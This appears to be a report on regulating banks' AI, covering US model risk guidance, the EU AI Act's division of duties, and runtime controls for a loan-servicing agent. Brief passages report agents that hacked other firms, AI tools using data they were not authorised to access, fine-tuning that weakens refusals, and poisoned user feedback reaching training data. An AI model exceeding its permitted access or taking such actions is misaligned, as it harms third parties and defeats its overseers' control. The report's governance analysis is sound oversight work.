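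Even for the scorecard, the guidance is optional. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", and they expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They dropped the annual review of models. They also dropped the explicit call for contingency plans in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable, which Sullivan & Cromwell advises banks that depend heavily on vendors to consider carefully.

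SR 11-7 was formally non-binding too, but it referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations, so banks had reason to treat it as more than advice. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion piece, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

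The exclusion therefore removes less than it might seem. The bank loses an agreed description of good practice for its agent, but it could have departed from that description anyway. It must still obey the law, so if the agent offered less help to customers of one ethnic group, the bank could not defend itself by arguing that the agent was not a "model". Supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. Under the footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI, banks should also use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover.

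Guidance on third-party risk also still applies to the bank's arrangements with the developer. The three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration have proposed replacing it with a new version, which would also be non-binding. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) gives 16 December as the new deadline for comments.

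### Why the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI

Some commentators think the agencies excluded these systems because the old method does not fit them. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees, arguing that SR 11-7 suited deterministic statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty that slowed careful deployment. The piece supports removing the framework but says that leaving nothing in its place is risky.

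Others think the technology is changing too fast for the agencies to write lasting guidance. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* takes this view and predicts that more guidance will follow. But it also calls validating these tools before deployment "nearly impossible", because vendors keep updating them and users keep finding new applications. This is a reason to think rules built for predictive models don't fit these tools, so the two explanations overlap.

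What the agencies should do next depends on why the April guidance excludes generative AI. If the old method does not fit the technology, they need to find another method, and the exclusion should be permanent. If the technology is changing too quickly, they could extend the guidance to it once the pace slows.

The wording favours the second explanation. The agencies give novelty and rapid change as their reasons, and they do not claim that validation or monitoring would fail. They also call the excluded systems "models". The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the agencies would request information about model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies would have had less reason to combine these subjects if they had already decided that model risk management could not work for these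 systems. Still, a footnote is weak evidence of motive, and "novel" could partly mean that existing methods are unsuitable.

In April, the OCC promised the request for information "in the near future". On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

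### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities". AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people. The OCC's term includes some predictive models, but the OCC refers examiners to the April guidance for those.

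The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars. Two components, cybersecurity and human oversight of the system's actions, appear under two pillars each. The examples in the last column apply the pillars to the loan-servicing agent.

| Pillar | Components | Example for the loan-servicing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which account changes the agent may make |
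| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if it changes the wrong schedule |
| Control | Human oversight of actions; cybersecurity; privacy and data governance; legal compliance; extensions of model risk management | Staff approval for unusual payment plans |
| Oversight | Human oversight of actions; governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named owner who receives error reports |
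| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | A way to suspend the agent and pass its cases to staff |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Results from the private tasks, and logs that an auditor can check |

The OCC suggests that a bank classify each use by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster lists further factors a bank might consider, including whether it can reverse an action, how sensitive the data are and what the system has permission to do.

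Suppose the bank runs its agent in three versions, all using the same rented model. The first drafts a letter for staff to edit. The second proposes a repayment schedule, which a person approves before it takes effect (a human-in-the-loop control). The third changes the schedule without prior approval, while staff watch and can intervene (a human-on-the-loop control). The risk rises with each version because the bank delegates more, although the model is no more sophisticated.

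This way of classifying systems makes the line between predictive and generative AI less important. A rules-based agent may not be a model under the April guidance, yet by the OCC's example it would rank above a language model used for drafting. A scorecard that automatically rejects applicants can do more harm than a chatbot that explains opening hours.

The OCC also reuses part of the older approach in a component called "Model Risk Management Extensions". Morrison Foerster reports that some model risk principles may be "instructive" for development, validation and monitoring. The bank could adapt how often, how thoroughly and how independently it validates a system, based on factors such as how fast the system changes, whether its answers vary between runs and whether a vendor updates it continuously. The bank met these same difficulties when it tried to test a rented model. Because the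 OCC responds by adjusting validation, its framework gives limited support to the idea that generative AI needs an entirely different method.

The OCC does not want examiners to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it does not require banks to set a separate limit on the AI risk they will accept. An agent's mistakes may add to operational, compliance or credit risk, and the bank should manage them under those headings. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly, which partly addresses the worry about writing guidance too early.

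The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners and, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Many banks will probably do so anyway to see what an examiner may ask about.

### Supervisors that kept one framework

Several supervisors outside the United States define the scope of their rules differently. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023. They define a model's output as quantitative or qualitative, so a system that writes letters can count as a model. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027, and included AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. In November 2025,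 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines that treat AI separately from other technology but cover generative AI and agents together with other kinds of AI, including predictive machine learning.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, also treats AI as one subject. In *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, Shannon Kelly, a former senior regulator, lists the twelve practices in the board's consultation paper. They include human oversight, data governance, explainability and third-party risk.

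A broad definition spares a bank some arguments about which systems count as models, but the bank still can't inspect the training data and weights, because the developer holds them. Differences between countries also create work. A banking group could have to validate an agent as a model in its British subsidiary while its American subsidiary uses the same agent without the model risk guidance covering it.

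### Systems that fall on both sides

The American boundary is hardest to apply when a bank combines the two kinds of model. Suppose a language model reads applicants' letters and estimates whether each person's loss of income is temporary, and the bank uses that estimate as a feature in the scorecard. The April guidance covers the scorecard and treats the quality of its inputs as part of model risk, but it excludes the language model that produced the estimate. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes auditors already tracing a similar chain, from a generative AI tool through a bank's credit models to its reserves for expected loan losses.

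Now suppose the bank drops the scorecard and asks the language model for the applicant's probability of default. The output is a quantitative estimate, but a generative model produced it. Kelly reads the exclusion as covering only generative and agentic AI that does not produce quantitative estimates, which would keep this system within the guidance. The footnote contains no such condition, so read literally, it excludes the system. The literal reading is awkward because it would let a bank take its default estimates out of the guidance by switching from a formula that a validator can read to a model that nobody at the bank can fully inspect.

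### Whether excluded systems get weaker review

Critics also worry that excluded systems will receive less scrutiny. The April guidance relies on each bank's own governance to cover these systems, which may not be ready to do so. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21 percent had a mature way of governing them. Banks may do better than companies in general because they have long experience of supervision.

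Supervisors' general powers are a less certain fallback than they used to be. The consulting firm Forvis Mazars explains in its *FinReg Focus* that the OCC no longer treats a breach of its safety and soundness standards as, by itself, a violation of law for enforcement purposes. The OCC can still act if the conduct meets another legal standard. Examiners' formal findings must also rest on objective facts and take account of financial risk. On that basis, examiners might find it difficult to criticise an agent that makes many small mistakes at customers' expense, although consumer protection law would still apply. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

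Examiners have paid attention to these systems, however. By June 2026, they were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) adds that examiners were particularly interested in whether AI tools used information the tools were not authorised to access. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who described growing efforts by banking regulators to contain AI risks.

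State agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have also acted through their umbrella group, which published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Examiners therefore show little sign of paying less attention to excluded systems, but they have no settled federal standard for judging what they find. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can use some of their existing tools. A group of attorneys general wants Congress to reverse the agencies' direction on agentic AI (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

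## The view that duties should be divided between model developers and downstream firms

American bank supervisors distinguished between kinds of model, while the European Union's AI Act distinguishes between a foundation model and the systems that firms build with it, and gives duties to the firms on each side. The argument for dividing duties this way is that neither the bank nor the developer can govern the agent from planning to retirement, because the bank has never seen the developer's training data and the developer has never seen the bank's hardship policy. If the law made one of them answer for everything, that firm would have to vouch for things it cannot check. On this view, each duty should fall on the firm that can perform it, so the developer answers for the model and its capabilities, and the downstream firm answers for its particular use of the model.

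| Duty | Who can perform it for the loan-servicing agent |
|---|---|
| Describe and filter the training data | The developer, which collected them |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | The developer, which can switch off safeguards and test before release |
| Protect the weights from theft | The developer, which keeps them on its own servers |
| Decide which account changes the agent may make | The bank |
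| Test the agent on hardship cases | The bank, which has past cases and knows its own policy |
| Explain a wrong repayment schedule | The bank, from its logs, with the developer's help if the model changed |

Dividing the duties also avoids duplicate work. If a thousand banks use the same model, one good set of tests by the developer can replace a thousand weaker ones. The duties in the last row are harder because they require the two firms to cooperate, and most objections to this view concern such duties.

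### The EU's two tracks

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent running on another firm's model therefore involves two regulated objects, the model and the agent. The model's developer has one set of duties. The agent's provider, the firm that develops it and puts it into service, has another, which depends on what the agent is for. The deployer, the firm that uses the agent, has a third. The Act does not define agents because its drafters chose to regulate what systems do rather than how engineers build them.

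Suppose the bank opens a branch in Ireland and uses both of its systems there. It built them for its own use, so it is both the provider and the deployer of each. The strictest duties on the system track apply to high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The scorecard would be high-risk if it counts as an AI system, which is debatable because its formula is so simple. If it does count, the bank would need a risk management process, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and robustness.

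The agent is harder to classify. Nannini and colleagues treat a customer-service agent as high-risk if a firm integrates it into credit decisions, and working out what a borrower can afford to repay comes close to a credit decision. If the agent is not high-risk, the bank's main duty under the Act is to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), guidelines that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 also require an agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting. The result could be strict rules for the scorecard and light ones for the agent, nearly the reverse of the American outcome.

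On the model track, the EU has kept the idea of a lifecycle but given the model its own. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start that lifecycle at the large pretraining run and include everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release. The developer must keep its documents up to date throughout. This partly addresses the problem of rented models changing while customers are using them, but the guidelines set no notice period, so the bank might receive an updated document after the updated model.

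### What developers must document and pass on

The Act requires four things of the developer of any general-purpose model, apart from some open-source releases.

| What the developer must produce | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for firms that build systems on the model | Those firms |
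| A policy for complying with copyright law | The Act does not require publication |
| A summary of the content used for training | Everyone |

The bank is entitled to the information for system builders and can read the public summary, but has no right to the full technical documentation. The information for system builders must cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it, where its training data came from, what type of data they are, and how the developer curated them. The Act thus sets a minimum for disclosure that would otherwise be up to the developer, though how much a downstream firm can learn from the documents in practice is a separate question.

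The bank can also complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if it thinks the developer has broken the rules. It has to give reasons and some evidence, which may be difficult if its complaint is that the developer gave it too little information.

### Application dates and the Commission's powers

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. The table lists the new dates for high-risk systems, from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the existing dates for models.

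| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

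The stand-alone group includes systems that control access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and credit is one of those services under the Act. So for sixteen months the Commission can fine the developer of the agent's model, while the high-risk rules for the bank's scorecard do not yet apply.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until they are substantially modified. This exemption suits a scorecard, which a bank can leave unchanged for years. An agent built on another company's model cannot stay unmodified for long, because the model's developer will eventually retire it.

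Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from model developers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce a risk and take a model off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

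In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, the first test of these powers. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, partly because it exempts research and testing before release. Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Until the Commission decides a case, nobody knows how strictly it will interpret developers' duties.

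The Omnibus also changed who supervises systems. Orrick explains that if a developer sells a finished agent built on its own model, the AI Office alone now oversees both the model and the agent. For the bank's agent, the AI Office oversees the model and a national authority oversees the system.

### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

Dividing duties this way requires a rule for downstream firms that modify the model itself. The Act does not specify how much a firm must change a model before it takes on a developer's duties. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that a firm does so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, the firm becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the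 original model.

For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

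C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

One third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose the bank fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, or about 20,000 customer letters of 500 tokens each:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The bank's fine-tuning is 500,000 times too small to reach the threshold. The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the bank would cross the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did. Here that means 5 trillion tokens, or ten billion letters.

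If the bank neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the developer used, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one that the EU classes as posing systemic risk. For the example model, which is ordinary, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²², 63 times lower than the one based on the developer's actual compute. A developer that does not disclose its compute therefore lowers the threshold for its customers, though the bank's own compute would still be almost 8,000 times below it.

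The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and its *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional. The Commission expects more modifications to meet it as firms use more compute to change models. A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the firm must also assess and reduce that risk.

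It can also be unclear who modified the model. When the bank fine-tunes it through a service on the developer's servers, the developer still controls the weights, and the guidelines leave such cases to be assessed individually.

The compute threshold is easy to apply and spares most firms a lot of paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger because compute measures the amount of training rather than its effect on the model. Fine-tuning on very little data can weaken a model's refusals. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a small modification made a significant difference, but a firm relying on the guidelines would have little reason to expect that.

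### Changing a system instead of a model

The Act has a separate test, "substantial modification", for high-risk systems. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

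| | One-third threshold | Substantial modification |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A general-purpose model | A high-risk system |
| Test | The compute used for the change | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose |
| Legal basis | The Commission's non-binding guidelines | The Act |
| Consequence | The modifier becomes the provider of the modified model | The system counts as new and needs another assessment, and whoever changed it becomes its provider |
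| Example | Training the 70-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens | Using a hiring tool to decide promotions |

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The vendor assessed none of these changes, so the retailer has probably made a substantial modification, which it could have done without training any model.

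A firm can also become the provider of a high-risk system by giving an ordinary one a new purpose. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company rents a general-purpose chat system and writes a prompt template that makes it turn CVs into a ranked shortlist. The chat system has not changed technically, but ranking job applicants is a high-risk purpose, so the company now has all the duties of a high-risk system's provider. By the same reasoning, if the bank told its agent to decide who gets new loans, that instruction could affect the bank's duties more than any amount of fine-tuning.

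Replacing the model underneath a high-risk system is a borderline case of substantial change. If a vendor swaps in a newer version that changes the system's accuracy, Schnurr thinks the classification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. Providers therefore have a reason to describe a wide range of future changes at the outset, as device manufacturers do in predetermined change control plans. Schnurr would exempt routine updates from the test for substantial change, but suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small changes have added up to a substantial one.

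That leniency would suit large technology firms. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the research series that includes Schnurr's paper, although none of them is responsible for its contents. Nannini and colleagues are stricter about agents, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace.

### Developer duties triggered by capability

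Intended purpose is a workable basis for duties on a hiring tool, but not for duties on the underlying model, which is also used for tutoring and loan letters. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so whatever its customers bought it for, and it can be dangerous before it has any customers, for example if someone steals the weights. Governments and developers have therefore increasingly tied developers' duties to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra safeguards are required whatever the intended use.

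The EU does this through its category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which covers models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 70-billion-parameter example falls somewhat below this threshold, at 6.3 × 10²⁴. The developer of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

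Developers should estimate their compute before the main training run begins and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, even if training has not finished. This timing is unusual for a product law. Developers can argue that their model lacks the relevant abilities, but they cannot escape the category by pointing to safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

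One weakness of the category is that it compares models with one another. The Commission expects the level of "the most advanced models" to rise over time, but an ability to help with cyberattacks does not become harmless when many models have it. The compute presumption has a different flaw, since developers may learn to reach the same ability with less training. The Commission can manage both problems if it acts quickly, because it can adjust the threshold and designate individual models that fall below it.

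Large developers have also published frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies that link tests of dangerous abilities to safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets thresholds for particular abilities. These policies track danger more directly than a count of operations does, but each company chooses its own thresholds and tests and can rewrite them.

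Three American states have turned such policies into legal duties.

| Law | In effect from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
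| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Broadly similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

SB 53 covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. The frameworks must also cover risks from the developers' internal use of their models.

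California thus uses compute and revenue to decide which firms the law covers, but lets those firms set their own capability thresholds, which they could set too high. The law limits this risk somewhat, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework and must publish any materially changed version with its reasons for the change. The audits in Illinois should add an outside check on whether developers follow their policies, but they will be less useful if a policy is weak to begin with.

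A wrong repayment schedule is far from a catastrophic risk, so the state laws don't cover the bank or its customers' payment plans. They set duties only for developers and leave those of downstream firms to banking and consumer law.

### The value chain in WHO and OECD guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) divided duties along similar lines in its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which accept more than one type of input, such as text and images. The guidance covers three phases. A developer designs and trains the model, a provider turns it into a health product or service, and a deployer, such as a hospital, uses that product or service. For each phase, the WHO lists the risks and what firms and governments can do about them.

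The provider phase is a useful addition to a simple split between developers and users. A hospital may buy a note-taking tool from a small company that rents its model from a large one, and each of the three knows something the others don't. The WHO also recommends that governments require independent audits and impact assessments after release when a model is widely used.

The WHO recommends that developers design models for well-defined tasks, with the accuracy those tasks need, which fits poorly with its other recommendations. This is a sensible standard for a note-taking tool, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the tasks in advance. The standard carries the assumptions of predictive modelling into guidance written for foundation models.

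The OECD's due-diligence guidance for responsible AI covers suppliers of inputs such as data, firms that develop and operate AI systems, and firms that use them. It applies the six steps the OECD uses for other supply chains. A firm adopts a policy, looks for harms connected to its business, prevents or reduces them, checks the results, reports on them and helps to remedy the harms.

The EU assigns duties by role, whereas the OECD bases them on each firm's connection to a harm. A firm may cause the harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it through a business relationship. If the bank's agent offers worse terms to customers who write in dialect, the bank has caused the harm. The developer may have contributed to it if it knew of the flaw and sold the model for such work anyway. A firm that is only linked to a harm should use its influence over the others, for example by making a purchase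 conditional on a fix.

Responsibilities overlap under this approach, so a problem is less likely to go unaddressed by both firms. The approach is also much less definite. Two firms can disagree in good faith about who contributed to what, and the guidance is voluntary.

### Gaps between firms

Critics of dividing duties by role object that every firm can fulfil its duties and still leave a harm for which no firm is responsible. Schnurr describes a hospital with systems from several vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, under a plan that its original assessment allowed. The risk scores become more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system now receives scores unlike those on which its vendor validated it, and it may miss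 patients who are getting worse. The combination has become more dangerous even though neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

The firms may not know about each other's changes. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how they should notify one another, and that a firm that modifies a system appears to have no direct duty to tell the original provider. A developer with thousands of customers cannot monitor them all. Batzolis and colleagues point out that feedback from users can return to the developer as training data. A customer who plants harmful feedback in one firm's application could then affect a later model that many firms rent.

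Agents widen the gap because the rule about changing a system's purpose depends on somebody having decided to change it. A company might give staff a general assistant with access to its files and calendars, and the assistant might start sorting job applicants while carrying out a broader instruction, although nobody deployed it for hiring.

Mayer Brown reports that the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems would treat a system as high-risk if its provider advertises it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. The law firm Arthur Cox says the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The guidelines would give the provider of a general assistant a reason to restrict it or accept responsibility for it.

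These rules may also encourage providers to disclaim high-risk uses and do nothing more. When a firm turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help by supplying information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should make such a change. Schnurr notes that a separate duty on suppliers of components has no matching exception, so it is unclear whether a disclaimer would release them from that duty.

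Defenders of dividing duties propose filling most of the remaining gaps with contracts. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) concedes that the provider of a high-risk system may be unable to identify every supplier behind it, let alone sign an agreement with each. Companies would instead pass information along the supply chain through their direct contracts, using model contract terms from the AI Office, and would share the most sensitive material only with regulators.

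Dividing duties this way is reasonable for the loan-servicing agent. The bank has one contract with the developer and can insist on notice of changes, and its customers can hold it accountable under existing law regardless of the contract. The division is less convincing for the hospital, where the two vendors may have no contract with each other. Somebody has to be responsible for the combination, and the hospital that connected the systems is the obvious candidate, provided the vendors tell it about their updates.

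### The burden on small firms

A small company that rents or downloads a model and adapts it might take on a large developer's obligations. On the model track, the one-third threshold mostly prevents this. A Commission spokesperson said in *The Stack*'s article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses modify existing models and that small modifications should not burden them unduly. The three state laws also place few duties on small developers, with the drawback that this includes small firms that train very capable models.

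Small firms have more to fear from the system track. The company that wrote a prompt template for ranking CVs did almost no technical work, yet it must set up a risk management process, prepare technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for changing a system's purpose could make providers of many ordinary users, such as a personnel department that summarises CVs with a general assistant.

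Orrick reports that the Omnibus extends measures for small businesses, including simpler documentation templates and lower caps on penalties, to companies with fewer than 750 employees that also meet a limit on turnover or assets. These measures make compliance cheaper without removing the duties. Keeping the duties seems right for a tool that ranks job applicants, because rejection harms an applicant just as much when the software belongs to a small company. Dividing duties also helps small firms because they have little bargaining power over large developers. A legal right to information about the model is therefore worth more to them than to a bank that could have negotiated for it.

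### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model gives up much of its control at release because it can no longer recall copies, correct a fault in all of them or see who has removed the safeguards. A division of duties that relies on developers to monitor and update their models after release is therefore less effective for these models.

The EU also exempts developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for system builders if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, charge nothing for it, and publish its weights and details of its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to pay do not qualify, which excludes some models loosely called open.

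The European Commission justifies the exemption for open models partly by their transparency. Firms can run tests on downloaded weights that they cannot run on a rented model. But the weights reveal little about training data, as the Commission acknowledges, so even exempt developers must publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. A downstream firm can therefore test an open model more thoroughly but may receive less documentation about it. A large bank may prefer that trade-off, while a small firm without a testing team probably would not.

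Some open-weight developers might prefer to avoid the EU. If a developer clearly excludes distribution and use of its model there, but a downstream firm still puts a system built on the model into service in the EU, the guidelines treat the downstream firm as the model's provider. The rule prevents a model from entering the market with nobody responsible for it. It also conflicts with the principle that each duty should fall on the firm able to perform it, because the downstream firm would have to account for training data it had never seen. In practice, the rule mainly deters firms from using such models in the EU, and a bank with Irish customers would do better to choose a model whose developer accepts the EU's terms.

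## The view that agents should be governed through their actions while running

Dividing duties between firms settles who must check the agent, but most of those checks happen before the agent starts work or after somebody changes it. Some researchers and governments think that is too early. An agent's risk depends on its tools, permissions, memory (the information it has stored from earlier conversations) and the systems it can reach, all of which can change after approval. The bank might approve the loan-servicing agent in March, connect it to a refund tool in May and rewrite the hardship policy in June. The model would be the same, but by June the agent could pay out money under rules that no validator had read. On this view, the bank should mainly control the agent's actions, meaning each tool call that reads or changes something outside the agent, by deciding whether to allow each one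 when the agent requests it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates access control, which governs the data a system may see, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. Access control is mostly enough for a scorecard, which only returns a number, but an agent can open an account for a good reason and then do the wrong thing with it.

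### One refund request

Suppose the bank agreed to a reduced payment plan with a customer, but its billing system charged her three late fees of $40 anyway. She writes to ask for the $120 back. The model reads her message, finds the fees and produces a request to the refund tool, and ordinary software handles the request from there.

The software first checks identity. The customer's login shows whose account is involved, and the agent's own credentials show which agent is making the request and which employee is responsible for that agent. The software then checks permission. The agent may use the refund tool only on the account in the current conversation, and the permission expires when the conversation ends. The tool rejects requests involving any other account, regardless of the model's output.

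The software then applies spending limits, such as $100 for a single refund without approval and $20,000 a day across all customers. The request is over $100, so it goes to an employee, who sees the amount, the three fees and the date of the payment plan. She can approve it, reject it or change the amount. The software records the request, the result of each check, the versions of the model and policy, her decision and the payment.

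If the refund was a mistake, the bank can reverse a credit to the customer's loan account, but it may never recover money it has sent to another bank. If the agent keeps requesting the same refund, the software suspends it and passes its cases to staff.

| Step | Related lifecycle control | What the step does to that control |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Inventory | Supplements it by linking each action to an entry and an owner |
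| Permission check | Purpose statement; feature selection | Enforces the statement, and partly replaces the feature list that the agent lacks |
| Spending limit | Validation | Supplements it by capping losses from errors that testing missed |
| Human approval | Approval at launch | Replaces it for the riskier actions |
| Logging | Documentation and monitoring | Supplements both with a record of each action |
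| Reversal | Retraining after errors | Replaces it as the first response, since the bank cannot retrain a rented model |
| Suspension | Retirement | Supplements it with a quick, temporary stop |

Most of the steps supplement an older control. They also miss harm that an agent causes by failing to act. If the agent wrongly tells the customer that the fees were correct, it never calls the refund tool, so none of the refund checks runs. The bank would find that error only by testing the agent on private tasks or reading its conversations.

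### Singapore's framework and the NIST initiative

Singapore has published detailed official guidance along these lines. According to the digital ministry's press release *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), the minister announced the first version at Davos on 22 January. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

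IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The bank can reduce either one. It could take away the refund tool and leave the agent free to plan its own steps, or keep the tool and make the agent follow a fixed procedure.

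The refund example follows IMDA's advice closely. Each agent should have a unique identity that can be traced to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It should have only the permissions its task requires, and never more than the person who delegated the task has. High-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, should require a person's approval, and so should unusual behaviour. If no approver is available, or the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, the software should block the action.

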